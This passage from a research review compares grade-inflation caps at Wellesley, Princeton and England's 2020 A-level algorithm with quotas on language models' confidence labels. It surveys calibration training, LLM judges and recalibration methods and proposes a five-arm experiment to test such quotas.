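The limit on average grades left instructors more freedom than a cap on A's, because they could keep giving many A's if they also gave more low grades. The equivalent for a model would be a limit on its average confidence, which could reduce the gap between average confidence and average accuracy without fixing how many answers got each label.

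In *The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College*, Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana (2014) used about 104,000 grades from 1998 to 2008 to compare departments that had to lower their grades with departments already under the limit, which were mostly in the sciences. Each figure below is the change in the affected departments relative to the change in the others.

| Outcome | Relative change |
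|---|---|
| Average grade | −0.17 points |
| Straight A's | −14 percentage points |
| A's and A-minuses | −18 percentage points |
| B-pluses | +7 percentage points |
| All B grades | +17 percentage points |
| C-minus or below | almost none |
| Enrolment in the capped courses | about −19% |
| Students majoring in the department | about −30% |

Grades moved from the A range into the B range, and instructors did not give very low grades to offset extra A's. Average grades settled close to the limit and slightly exceeded it from spring 2006 on.

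The study also contains the best evidence among these cases that a limit made grades more informative. If instructors had lowered all grades equally, each group of students would have lost about 0.17 points. But students who scored in the bottom 5% on a quantitative reasoning test taken on arrival lost 0.33, and those with the lowest verbal test scores lost 0.30. Grades in the affected departments therefore became more closely related to an outside measure of preparation. The earlier crowding at the top had partly hidden this relationship.

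This evidence is indirect, since an entry test doesn't measure the quality of a student's later work. Black students' grades also fell by more than average, by 0.36 points. Butcher and colleagues suggest that the cap may have revealed existing gaps, but they also consider whether pressure over grades made some students perform worse. They did not test whether the new grades predicted later results better than the old ones.

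The fall in enrolment hurt the affected departments. The cap probably caused it, because enrolment in advanced courses, which the cap didn't cover, showed no similar fall at the time. Students' entry scores in the affected courses didn't change noticeably relative to those in other courses, which makes it less likely that grades fell because stronger students had left. Students also rated their instructors 0.11 points lower on a four-point scale.

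Wellesley ended the cap in fall 2019. *Changes to Wellesley College's Grading Policy* (Shennan, 2019) announced that departments would discuss their grading every year instead. Students had long worried that strict grading would disadvantage them against applicants from other colleges. Some online job applications wouldn't accept a GPA below 3.5.

### Comparable grades and a meaningful A

The best argument for limiting grades is that some instructors grade more leniently than others. Before Wellesley's cap, at least three departments gave average grades more than a third of a letter above the limit, while chemistry and economics were below it. A student's GPA therefore depended partly on which subjects she chose. The cap narrowed these differences but didn't remove them. Princeton Alumni Weekly reported that at Princeton in 2008–11, the share of A's still ranged from 36.7% in the natural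 sciences to 43.2% in the humanities.

Schwartz attributes most of the difference in the share of A's between Harvard's divisions to class size, since the humanities have more small classes. But his figures also show a difference among larger classes, where 71% of arts and humanities grades were A's, compared with 61% across all divisions. That difference could reflect lenient grading or better work, and a uniform cap, like forced ranking of employees, would remove it in either case.

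The other argument is that a cap restores distinctions among the top students. Harvard officials spoke to admissions deans at law and medical schools, who all said the proposed cap would make grades much more useful. One law school dean called Harvard's current grades "almost useless". These deans read transcripts for a living, so their view deserves weight, although they were judging a proposal rather than its results.

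An alternative to fixing the distribution of grades is to tell readers how common each grade is. Cornell began publishing the median grade of each course in 1996. According to research that Butcher and colleagues cite, more students then chose leniently graded courses, and grade inflation accelerated. Publishing how often a model uses each confidence label wouldn't have this side effect, which depends on students choosing their courses.

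Yale's experience suggests that giving instructors information about grades isn't enough to lower them either. Claybaugh reports that Yale circulated data about grades among its faculty, but grades stayed high. In 2013 a Yale committee proposed numerical grades with guidelines for their distribution, but the university had not adopted the proposal when Yale Daily News covered the end of Princeton's policy. The College Fix's *Yale proposal to cap A grades could pit students against each other* (2026) covers a new proposal to cap A's.

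### England's 2020 algorithm

England went furthest in trying to make grades comparable. In March 2020 the government cancelled the summer's exams because of the coronavirus, including the A levels that decide most university places. According to *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, pupils would instead receive the grade they would most likely have achieved. In each subject, teachers submitted a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils from strongest to weakest. Ofqual (2020), the exam regulator, said it would standardise the results to make grades comparable between schools.

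In outline, the algorithm worked like this for a large class:

1. Take the school's results in the subject from recent years, and find the share of pupils at each grade.
2. Adjust those shares if this year's pupils had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors.
3. List this year's pupils in their teachers' order.
4. Hand out the grades from the top of the list until each grade's share runs out.

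The algorithm set an exact quota of grades for each school and subject. In large classes it didn't use the grades teachers had given, so lenient teachers couldn't raise their pupils' results. It also kept the order in which teachers had ranked their pupils. But comparisons between pupils at different schools now depended heavily on how earlier pupils at those schools had done.

As with quotas on small teams, even perfect rankings would not have prevented errors. Suppose a school enters 20 pupils a year, each with a 5% chance of deserving an A, and is allowed one A based on its past results. At least one deserving pupil will miss out in about 26% of years, and an undeserving pupil will get the A in about 36%.

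Strong pupils at historically weak schools faced the greatest risk. If each pupil at a school has a 2% chance of deserving the top grade, there is a 30% chance that none of its last 60 pupils earned one. With no top grade in the school's past results, an exceptional pupil could not get one even if the teachers ranked that pupil first. The adjustment for earlier exams helped little, because it shifted the whole class's distribution and one outstanding pupil barely changes a class average.

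Small classes had too few past results to set a reliable distribution, so the algorithm relied partly or entirely on teachers' grades for them. Those grades tended to be generous, so schools with small classes benefited. Harvard's four extra A's give small classes a similar advantage for the same statistical reason.

Nobody can say exactly how many of the 2020 grades were wrong, because the exams never took place. A test on earlier years can compare the algorithm's grades with real results, but teachers had not ranked their pupils for this purpose in those years. Such a test can therefore show how well a school's past results predict its grade distribution, but not how accurately the teachers' rankings would have assigned those grades to individual pupils.

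The government and Ofqual abandoned the algorithm within days of the A-level results, after protests by pupils whose grades it had lowered. Ofqual's *Changes to awarding of GCSE, AS and A level, Extended Project Qualification* (2020) gave each pupil the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated grade.

Giving each pupil the higher of the two grades helped those whom the quota had marked down, but it also kept every error in a pupil's favour. If both grades were right on average and had independent errors with a standard deviation of one grade, the higher one would be about 0.56 of a grade too high on average. Generous marking by teachers would have increased this excess.

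## What happens when models are made to rank or spread their judgments?

England's algorithm took the ranking of pupils from their teachers and the number of each grade from past results. With a quota on confidence labels, the model would similarly rank its answers by how likely they are to be right, and the designer would set how many get each label. This makes sense if models are better at ranking answers than at choosing a confidence level for each one.

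There is no direct test of a quota on a model's confidence labels. The nearest evidence comes from training methods that widen the spread of labels, models that score other people's work, and a method in which a model picks which of two answers it is more confident in.

### Training that spreads the labels

Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to a direct test. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with rewards that depend on a whole batch of answers. One reward divides the confidence scale into 100 equal bins. If a bin holds a share m of the batch, each answer in it earns

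1 − 100m

The reward is zero when the bin holds exactly 1% of the batch, positive when it holds less and negative when it holds more. Averaged over the batch, it equals

−100 · Σ (m − 0.01)²

This is the penalty introduced earlier for missing target shares, with the same target for every bin. The method therefore enforces a quota, but the penalty is weak. The reward can't fall below −1, so an answer in a bin with 2% of the batch loses as much as one in a bin with 60%.

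Equal shares are a poor quota for calibration. Their average label is 0.5, but the model solved about 73% of the mathematics problems, so labels that met the quota exactly would have an ECE of at least 0.23. But Rodriguez and Rohrbach wanted finer distinctions among confident answers, so that a user could accept more of them while keeping errors below a chosen limit. They added a second spreading reward, for confidence values that few other answers in the batch share, and a "coverage" reward. The coverage reward uses the cut-off that would let a user accept the most answers in the batch within the error limit, and is higher for right answers above that cut-off and wrong answers below it.

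The table compares versions of the training. The second column gives the share of mathematics answers a user could accept with at most 5% of them wrong. The last two columns give the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all possible cut-offs, so lower is better.

| Confidence rewards | Usable at 5% error | Average error, mathematics | Average error, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score only | 0.8% | 19.3% | 38.7% |
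| Brier and both spreading rewards | 16.3% | 19.3% | 41.5% |
| Brier, coverage and rare values | 20.1% | 14.7% | 34.3% |
| All of them | 42.4% | 12.5% | 37.7% |

Spreading the labels without the coverage reward gave users more usable cut-offs, but it did not improve the ordering of answers overall and made it worse on subjects other than mathematics. Adding the equal-shares reward to the coverage reward doubled the share of usable answers in mathematics. On other subjects the average error rose, partly because the model answered fewer questions correctly (53.6% instead of 60.2%). A spreading reward seems to be useful when something else teaches the model which label each answer should get.

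On mathematics, the full method also had better ordering but worse calibration than training with the Brier score only. Even after a recalibration map, its ECE was 0.125, against 0.087. Its AUROC was 0.837, against 0.678, and its Brier score was also better, at 0.148 against 0.166.

Wang and colleagues, who explained why training rarely revives labels that a model has stopped using, put a quota on the training examples instead. They collected a model's answers and scored each one 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. They then set each answer's target confidence to the average of that score and the share of attempts at the same question that were right. Since 61% of the targets were exactly 0 or 1, they drew equal numbers of examples for each target value and trained Qwen3-8B to imitate those examples.

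| Questions | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight mathematics sets | ECE | 0.344 | 0.142 |
| | AUROC | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Eight general sets | ECE | 0.469 | 0.255 |
| | AUROC | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| PopQA (21% right) | ECE | 0.641 | 0.257 |
| | AUROC | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| DROP (80% right) | Brier score | 0.182 | 0.333 |

On the general questions, which were unlike those in training, the labels became better calibrated but ranked the answers less well. The gain on PopQA came from lower confidence on questions that the model usually got wrong. On DROP, a reading test that the model usually got right, the same lower confidence nearly doubled the Brier score. A fixed quota would probably have the same effect when moved from hard questions to easy ones.

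The equal shares probably did not cause the improvement in calibration. Wang and colleagues report that calibration was about as good without the balancing, which mainly widened the range of labels. They also tried targets from other methods. Targets from one method covered the whole scale but reflected only how often the model repeated an answer, and the trained model's AUROC was 0.58. Targets from another method were almost all between 0.7 and 0.9, and the AUROC was 0.75. The more widely spread targets did worse because they were less informative about which answers were right.

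The balanced examples were more valuable as preparation for training with a reward. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that on programming tasks, models kept using a few confidence values for right and wrong answers alike, even after training that rewarded calibration. When Wang and colleagues applied such a reward after the balanced examples, the model used the equivalent of 73 equally common values on general questions, compared with seven with the reward alone. Its ECE was 0.18 instead of 0.31, and its AUROC was 0.71 instead of 0.69. This supports the idea that rewarding calibration works better once a model already uses its rare labels. But the examples also taught the model about correctness, so the wider spread can't account for all of the improvement.

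### Similar order, different levels

Developers often use a language model as a judge to score essays or other models' answers. This is similar to labeling confidence, because the judge must put items in order and choose a level for each. But a judge rates quality rather than confidence in its own answers, and researchers usually compare its scores with human opinion, which varies.

Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, tested both abilities using 45,796 ratings of AI responses to workplace tasks. The raters reported experience in the relevant occupation. They used a nine-point scale on which 7 meant that a manager could use the response without edits, and Lyu and Thompson counted scores of 7 or more as acceptable. Lyu and Thompson compared 33 judges, built from six model families with different prompts and training, on 4,501 of the ratings.

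To measure ordering, the researchers took pairs of responses to the same task that workers had rated differently. A judge earned one point for matching the workers' order, half a point for a tie and nothing for reversing the order. The median judge scored 0.631, and all 33 beat the 0.5 expected from chance. The judges varied far more in the share of responses they found acceptable, which ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%, compared with 61.1% for the workers.

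| Judge | Pair accuracy | Average score relative to workers | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.595 | −3.23 | 3.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained on worker ratings | 0.596 | +1.21 | about 90% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.545 | +0.12 | 78.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.507 | +0.91 | 97.9% |
| Simple word-frequency model | 0.643 | −0.05 | 43.5% |

The first two judges ranked responses equally well, but their average scores differed by 4.4 points out of nine. GPT-OSS-120B had nearly the right average, but its scores clustered around the threshold, so it still accepted far too many responses.

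A quota of 61% "acceptable" would correct the total for every judge in the table. This would be a real improvement for Opus, because its ranking would determine which responses passed. Llama gave almost everything an 8 and put only 5% of the pairs in any order, so it would have to fill the quota nearly at random, and the correct total wouldn't show this. Even the better judges ranked responses only modestly well. The word-frequency model, trained on the workers' ratings, came close to the best judge's 0.658.

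Other studies also find that models' score levels are less stable than the order in which they rank answers. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade student essays. On essays for Brazil's national school exam, marked out of 1,000, the harshest model's average score was 219 points below the most lenient model's, although the models' correlations with human grades all lay between 0.47 and 0.56. Moving to a newer version of a model shifted its average score by up to 133 points. A quota would cancel such a shift, but it would also cancel a rise in scores caused by better essays.

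Small changes to a prompt can also change the scores a model gives. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) reversed the order in which the prompt described the scores from 1 to 5, and GPT-4o changed 23.6% of its scores on one benchmark. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) had models score solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Qwen judges put most of their scores near 10, while GPT-OSS judges used much more of the scale. Rewording the prompt changed how the GPT-OSS judges used the scale, but their rankings before and after correlated above 0.9. Each ranking averaged 64 scores per solution, so a ranking based on one score per solution would be less stable.

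A judge that gives two responses the same coarse score may still be able to rank them. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) compared a judge's scores from 1 to 5 with its direct choices between two responses. For Llama-3.1-70B, the two conflicted in 23.3% of pairs, including pairs where the scores tied but the direct choice did not. Using a 100-point scale and averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, cut this to 14.9%. The direct choices were also sometimes inconsistent with each other, such as when the judge preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Applying a quota requires a single ranking of the answers, so a designer would have to resolve such cycles first.

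### Scoring answers together

The obvious way to help a model follow a quota is to show it all the answers at once. Lyu and Thompson's results suggest that this improves the ordering of the answers but can lose information about levels. For six models, they compared scoring one response at a time with scoring a task's responses together, after an example with real worker ratings. Most tasks had about five responses. Scoring them together improved the ordering for all six models.

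Under the joint prompt, the pair accuracy of the Qwen model trained on worker ratings rose from 0.596 to 0.658. But the model became worse at identifying which tasks had better responses overall: the correlation between its average score for a task and the workers' average fell from 0.215 to 0.096. For whole occupations, the correlation fell from 0.254 to 0.087. Both declines appeared again on a second set of tasks, under criteria that Lyu and Thompson had fixed beforehand. An earlier version of the same model showed a similar decline, but the four untrained models showed no clear change. The joint prompt also replaced a 35-field questionnaire with a single rating, so joint scoring may not be the only cause of the decline.

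The problem seems to be that the trained model gave each group a similar set of scores, whether its responses were good or bad, as if every group had a quota. When the model scored responses together, only 18% of the variation in its scores was between groups, compared with 38% when it scored them separately. A response's rank within its group accounted for 90% of the remaining variation. An explicit quota would go further and give every group exactly the same average, as forced ranking does with strong and weak teams.

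To get around this, Lyu and Thompson took the scores a model had given separately and rearranged them within each group to follow the order from joint scoring. Each group kept its own average, and the ordering improved a little. The rearrangement recovered 27% of the gain from joint scoring in the trained Qwen model, and between 9% and 54% across the six models. This method works like a quota with different shares for each group. The shares come from the model's own separate scores, so the method keeps any general bias in those scores. A designer with outside information about each group's difficulty could set better shares.

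### Asking which answer is surer

Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025), in *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, applied comparisons to confidence itself. Their method, relative confidence estimation, works as follows:

1. The model answers every question in a set.
2. Each question is paired at random with up to 15 others. For each pair, the model sees both questions and its own answers, and says which it is more confident it answered correctly.
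3. A ranking method of the kind used for chess players turns these choices into a score for each question.
4. A final step stretches the scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.

One of the ranking methods, the Bradley–Terry model, gives question i a strength sᵢ and assumes that

chance that i beats j = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

It then finds the strengths that best fit the model's choices.

Shrivastava and colleagues tested five models on 14 multiple-choice sets. They measured accuracy on each model's most confident answers, averaged over how many of those answers a user accepts. Compared with asking for a number from 0 to 1, relative confidence raised this average by 6.1 percentage points for Llama 3.1 405B, 4.1 for GPT-4, 3.2 for both GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 1.1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Part of the benefit may come from asking many times, since the average gain was 1.7 points over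 a method that sampled 15 answers and confidence numbers per question, and Claude did slightly worse with relative confidence than with that method.

Claude gained least because its ordinary confidence numbers were already good. All five models are now old, and the method's advantage may be smaller for newer models that state their confidence better. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) has since applied the method to programming questions.

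When GPT-4o chose the easier of two questions without seeing its own answers, the measure fell from 87.2% to 81.9%, below the 84.0% from asking it for a confidence number. Much of the ordering therefore came from judging its answers rather than recognising hard questions.

The stretched scores aren't probabilities, even though they run from 0 to 1. In the Bradley–Terry formula, doubling every strength doesn't change the predicted choices, so we can't infer from the choices how strong the whole set is. A model that got every question wrong could make the same choices as one that got every question right, and stretching would still give the strongest question a score of 1 and the weakest a score of 0.

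Suppose the method ranked the 100 answers in the running example perfectly and gave the three levels of belief evenly spaced scores. The top 60 answers would score 1, the next 30 would score 0.5 and the last ten would score 0. The AUROC would be 0.71, the same as for honest labels, but the ECE would be 0.17. The Brier score would be 0.185, worse than labelling every answer "high".

A quota could turn a ranking into confidence labels. The designer would sort the answers by relative confidence, then label the top 60 "high", the next 30 "medium" and the last 10 "low". If the quota set the right share for each label, this would restore the honest labels and their Brier score of 0.142. Nobody appears to have tested ranking combined with a quota.

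### Meeting a quota one question at a time

A model usually has to answer one question without knowing what the next will be, but a prompt can still specify what share of answers should receive each rating. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) includes such a prompt for scoring essays from 1 to 6, written by an automatic method for improving prompts. Under this prompt, the model should choose scores that, "if applied uniformly", would give about 2% of essays a 1, 2% a 2, 10% a 3, 52% a 4, 28% a 5 and 6% a 6.

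For a single essay, these shares are background information. A judge whose idea of a 4 is too strict or too lenient can use them to adjust, since they show that a 4 is common and a 1 is rare, but they don't show whether this essay belongs in the top 6%. If the shares are correct and a judge can't tell good essays from bad ones, its best guess is always 4, which is right 52% of the time but doesn't match the target shares. Picking scores at random in the required shares would meet the target in the long run but be right only 36% of the time. A judge that tries to be accurate will therefore bunch its scores more than the prompt requires, unless it can order the essays perfectly.

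Even a model that labels every answer correctly would rarely meet an exact quota this way, because batches vary by chance. If the running example's 60/30/10 mix is a long-run average, the correct labels will match it exactly in only about 1% of batches of 100.

Keeping a running count of labels would enforce the quota, but with more error than seeing the whole batch first. Suppose the quota is 60 "high", 30 "medium" and 10 "low", but 66 answers deserve "high", 26 "medium" and 8 "low", and the last six all deserve "high". A model that has labelled honestly until then has only four "medium" and two "low" labels left, which gives a total squared error of 0.48. If it had seen all 100 answers first, it could have met the quota by moving eight answers down one level each, with an error of 0.32.

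A program outside the model could collect answers from many conversations and assign the labels itself. This would satisfy the quota exactly, but each person's label would depend on what other users had asked. An answer could drop from "high" to "medium" because others asked easier questions that hour. Users would also have to wait until the program had collected enough answers to label.

The model can also compare each new answer with a fixed set of reference answers instead of the rest of its batch. If the model is surer of the new answer than of most of the references, the program labels it "high". Answers to harder questions can still receive fewer "high" labels because they lose more comparisons. With 15 references drawn at random, though, chance would put the estimated position of a middling answer off by about 13 percentage points, even if the model made every comparison correctly.

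Showing a model a rated example can move its scores further from human ratings. In one of Lyu and Thompson's tests, untrained Qwen3.5-9B scored responses 1.09 points below workers on average. After it saw an example with real worker ratings, the gap grew to 2.01 points. Its ordering of the responses improved slightly, with the correlation between its scores and the workers' rising from 0.109 to 0.138. Showing it the responses together, without the example, raised the correlation more, to 0.191, although the joint prompt again used a shorter questionnaire.

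A model can be trained on batches of answers and then used without a batch. Rodriguez and Rohrbach's model gave each answer and its confidence independently of the other answers, and only the training reward depended on them. The choice of training batch still mattered. Users could accept 42.4% of mathematics answers at 5% error when the rewards compared 384 answers to 12 questions, but none when the rewards compared 32 answers to a single question. Rodriguez and Rohrbach think the smaller batches gave unreliable cut-offs. A batch with one question also gives the model no practice in comparing easy questions with hard ones.

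A model trained to spread its confidence labels can still lower them when questions get harder. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, training on balanced examples widened the range of labels the model used without fixing how often it used each one. When this training came before the calibration reward, the correlation between average confidence and accuracy across the eight general question sets rose from 0.51 to 0.73.

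## How would one test a quota, and against which alternatives?

Developers have two established ways to improve confidence labels. They can correct the model's stated confidence afterwards with a recalibration map, or train the model to state its confidence more accurately. A quota is worth using only if it adds something to these methods, so a fair test has to include them.

### Fitting a recalibration map

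The developer fits the map on a few hundred answered questions, then applies it unchanged to the model's confidence on new ones. The three common maps differ in flexibility. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling both work on the log-odds of the stated confidence c, logit(c) = ln(c / (1 − c)). The function σ turns log-odds back into a probability.

- Temperature scaling: σ(logit(c) / T), with one number, T, to fit.
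- Platt scaling: σ(a · logit(c) + b), with two numbers, a and b, to fit.
- Isotonic regression: no fixed formula. It starts with the observed accuracy at each stated level and merges neighbouring levels wherever a higher level has lower accuracy, until accuracy never falls as stated confidence rises.

The overconfident model in the running example assigns confidences of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90 to answers whose true chances of being correct are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. The table shows each map's output for those three confidences.

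| Map | 0.99 becomes | 0.95 becomes | 0.90 becomes | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.169 |
| Temperature (T = 2.09) | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.055 |
| Platt (a = 0.92, b = −2.01) | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.011 |
| Isotonic | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0 |

A temperature above 1 pulls every confidence towards 0.5 but never past it. If a model's confidence is always above 0.5 and it is right less than half the time, no temperature can calibrate it. Shen proves that its ECE will exceed 0.5 minus its accuracy at any temperature. Qwen2.5-0.5B was right on 22.4% of questions about common misconceptions, so temperature scaling could not lower its ECE to 0.276. The best temperature gave an ECE of 0.283, while Platt scaling reduced it to 0.060.

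*Wired for Overconfidence* reports the same pattern for Llama-3.2-3B on obscure facts, where temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 0.568 to 0.302 and Platt scaling reduced it to 0.008. The model was much less overconfident on broad exam questions, and there temperature scaling did slightly better than Platt scaling (0.021 against 0.026). *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) likewise found Platt scaling consistently competitive and temperature scaling generally ineffective. Isotonic regression often matches Platt scaling on ECE, but it merges confidence levels, which leaves a user fewer places to set a cut-off. In Shen's tests it reduced the average number of distinct levels from 20.2 to 5.3. Platt scaling is therefore the natural map to compare with a quota.

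Fitting a calibration map doesn't take much data. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) fitted maps to the probabilities that models gave to the tokens of their mathematics answers, and using just 50 answered questions helped a lot. It matters more that the questions resemble those the map will be used on. Llama-3.1-8B solved 82.4% of an ordinary set of problems and 35.0% of a harder set. An isotonic map fitted on the ordinary set reduced the ECE on the harder set from 0.622 to 0.413, but one fitted on the harder set raised the ECE on the ordinary set from 0.166 to 0.355.

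Using another model's map can be worse still. Qwen3-4B's map raised Llama's ECE by 0.458 on the ordinary problems. Shen also found that maps transfer poorly. Over 14 combinations of model and task, the average ECE was 0.157 with one shared temperature, 0.155 with a separate temperature for each task, and 0.072 with a separate one for each combination. A map needs refitting for each model and each kind of question, and a quota based on past accuracy would too.

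### Training the model to state its confidence

ConfTuner, the method of Li and colleagues described earlier, trains a model with a Brier penalty on its confidence numbers. Training took only 2,000 examples and four minutes on four graphics processors. The training questions all required several steps of reasoning. The table compares results on such questions with averages over four other sets, which covered trivia, implicit reasoning, grade-school mathematics and common misconceptions.

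| Model | ECE, familiar questions | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.480 → 0.041 | 0.226 → 0.125 | 0.57 → 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.631 → 0.421 | 0.315 → 0.254 | 0.60 → 0.68 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.677 → 0.103 | 0.380 → 0.210 | 0.52 → 0.65 |

No strictly increasing map could have produced the rise in AUROC. Training also carried over from percentages to words: when Li and colleagues trained Llama on percentages and then asked it for "high", "medium" or "low", its average AUROC over all five sets was 0.65, compared with 0.57 for the untrained model. But a proper scoring rule guarantees the best possible labels only if training finds them, and Qwen's ECE of 0.421 after training suggests that it may not.

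Reinforcement learning can train a model's answers and confidence together. Damani and colleagues used the reward described earlier, which gives one point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier penalty. They compared it with a reward for correctness alone, and with a second model trained to judge the first model's answers. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) repeated the comparison with a newer model and added their own reward. In the table, "new" means question types that were absent from training.

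| Model and training questions | Method | ECE, familiar | ECE, new | AUROC, new | Accuracy, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, multi-step questions | Correctness only | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 53.9% |
| | Correctness only, second model judges | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 53.9% |
| | Correctness minus Brier | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 56.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | Correctness only | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 47.2% |
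| | Correctness only, second model judges | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 47.2% |
| | Correctness minus Brier | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.66 | 51.0% |
| | RL-ARC | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.69 | 51.6% |

On new kinds of question, the Brier reward roughly halved the ECE and made the labels useful for ranking answers by how likely they were to be correct. The ECE was still about 0.2, which is large, so calibration needs to be checked on each kind of question even after training. The improvement came mostly from the reward rather than from prompting. When Damani and colleagues asked the model trained on correctness alone to write out an analysis of its uncertainty, its ECE on familiar questions fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

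RL-ARC also asks the model how confident it is in its reasoning. When the answer is right, the reward subtracts the squared gap between the two confidences. When the answer is wrong, it subtracts the square of the reasoning confidence. These additions mean that the reward is no longer proper. If both penalties have weight λ and the model believes its answer has probability b of being right, it earns the most by stating

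b / (1 + λb(1 − b))

which is below b for any uncertain answer. With λ = 1 and a belief of 0.7, the best report is 0.58. Understatement may well help on unfamiliar questions, where models are usually overconfident. For Qwen2.5-7B trained on mathematics, RL-ARC lowered the ECE on new kinds of question from 0.20 to 0.16 compared with the plain Brier reward, and the AUROC stayed at 0.54. That looks more like a general lowering of confidence than better knowledge of which answers are right.

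Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, gave a model a reward of 2p − p² for a right answer with confidence p, and −p² for a wrong one. This is algebraically the same as the reward Damani and colleagues used. After training, the ECE on factual questions fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of wrong answers with confidence above 0.7 fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

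Guo and colleagues also compared training with recalibration. Over five sets of questions, the trained model had an ECE of 0.036, against 0.185 for the untrained model recalibrated with a single temperature. But the untrained model's answers matched the reference answer only about a quarter of the time, and temperature scaling does worst when accuracy is that low. Platt scaling would have been a stronger baseline and might have closed much of the gap.

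One can also combine maps with training. In *Uncertainty Distillation*, Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025) sampled 100 answers to each of 20,000 questions and counted how often the model gave each answer. They used an isotonic map to turn these frequencies into probabilities, sorted the probabilities into five labels from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence", and trained the model to write the label after its answer. On broad exam questions, the trained Llama-3.2-3B had an AUROC of 0.743, compared with 0.548 when they asked the untrained model for its confidence. Answers with the top label were right 76% of the time instead of 65%. However, overall accuracy was much lower, at 53.2% instead of 61.3%.

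### Five arms

The experiment needs five conditions, or arms. The model should first answer every question once, so that all five arms label the same answers. Every arm should show the model the same batches of, say, 100 answers. Lyu and Thompson's judges usually ordered responses better when they saw them together, and without shared batches that improvement would be wrongly attributed to the quota. Shuffling the answers within each batch guards against a model that assigns labels by position.

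1. **Free labels.** The model labels each answer "high" (0.9), "medium" (0.7) or "low" (0.5) as it sees fit.
2. **Free labels plus a map.** A Platt map, fitted on separate answered questions, corrects the free labels.
3. **A quota from held-out accuracy.** The same answered questions supply the shares. The developer groups them by an outside measure of difficulty and counts how many fall nearest to each label's stated accuracy.
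4. **A deliberately wrong quota.** The shares are well off, such as 40/30/30 where 60/30/10 is right.
5. **Software sorting.** A program takes the free labels from the first arm, sorts the answers by them, and relabels them to fit the quota in the third arm. It breaks ties at random.

The software has no information about the answers beyond the model's original output. If the quota does no better than the software, the model has only relabelled its answers. The next table gives the expected Brier scores for three models that all give the answers in the running example. One writes 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90 in the right order. The other two label everything "high", but one of them could order its answers if required to.

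| Arm | Ordered but overconfident | All "high", hidden order | All "high", no order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labels | 0.182 | 0.170 | 0.170 |
| Free labels plus a map | 0.142 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Quota 60/30/10 | 0.142 | 0.142 | 0.178 |
| Wrong quota 40/30/30 | 0.158 | 0.158 | 0.194 |
| Software sorting, 60/30/10 | 0.142 | 0.178 | 0.178 |

For the overconfident model, the quota improves the Brier score by 0.040 and eliminates the calibration error, but the software does exactly as well without querying the model again. In an experiment with only the first and third arms, the quota would look like a large success because the software would not be there for comparison. The quota beats both the map and the software only for the model with a hidden order.

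The comparison with the software is also easy to interpret. Both arms label the same answers and use each label equally often, so the squares of the labels add up to the same total in both. With a for the accuracy over all answers, the difference in Brier score reduces to

Brier (software) − Brier (quota) = 2a · (average label on right answers under the quota − average label on right answers under the software)

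For the model with a hidden order, these averages are 0.8225 and 0.80, and the difference is 2 × 0.8 × 0.0225, or 0.036. A model under a quota beats the program only by putting higher labels on right answers. If the model miscounts and slightly misses its quota, the program should copy the shares the model actually produced, because the formula holds only if the two sets of shares match.

When most free labels are identical, a program that breaks ties at random is a weak baseline. A second version could break ties using the digit probabilities, where developers can see them, or relative confidence estimation. A quota that beat random tie-breaking but not these methods would still be somewhat useful to developers who can see only the model's text.

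Comparing the wrong quota with the right one shows how much the exact shares matter. If a developer fits a separate map to the labels from each quota and both quotas then score almost equally well, the benefit came from making the model spread its labels, and the developer doesn't need to estimate the right shares very precisely.

A further test would run all five arms on a model already trained with a Brier reward. Such a model reports more of what it can tell about which answers are likely to be correct, so a quota has less to bring out. A quota that helped only models without this training would not be useful for long.

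### What to measure

The main outcome should be the Brier score. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of recalibrating models that judge other models' answers, uses the Brier score and a logarithmic score as its main outcomes. It treats expected calibration error (ECE) as secondary because ECE can reward constant, uninformative predictions. ECE could also reward uninformative labels under a quota, because the quota's designer chooses the average label.

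The report should give the accuracy under each of the three labels to show where any change comes from. A cap on "high" labels can make "high" more reliable but "low" less informative, as happened with stock recommendations. The AUROC shows whether the ordering improved.

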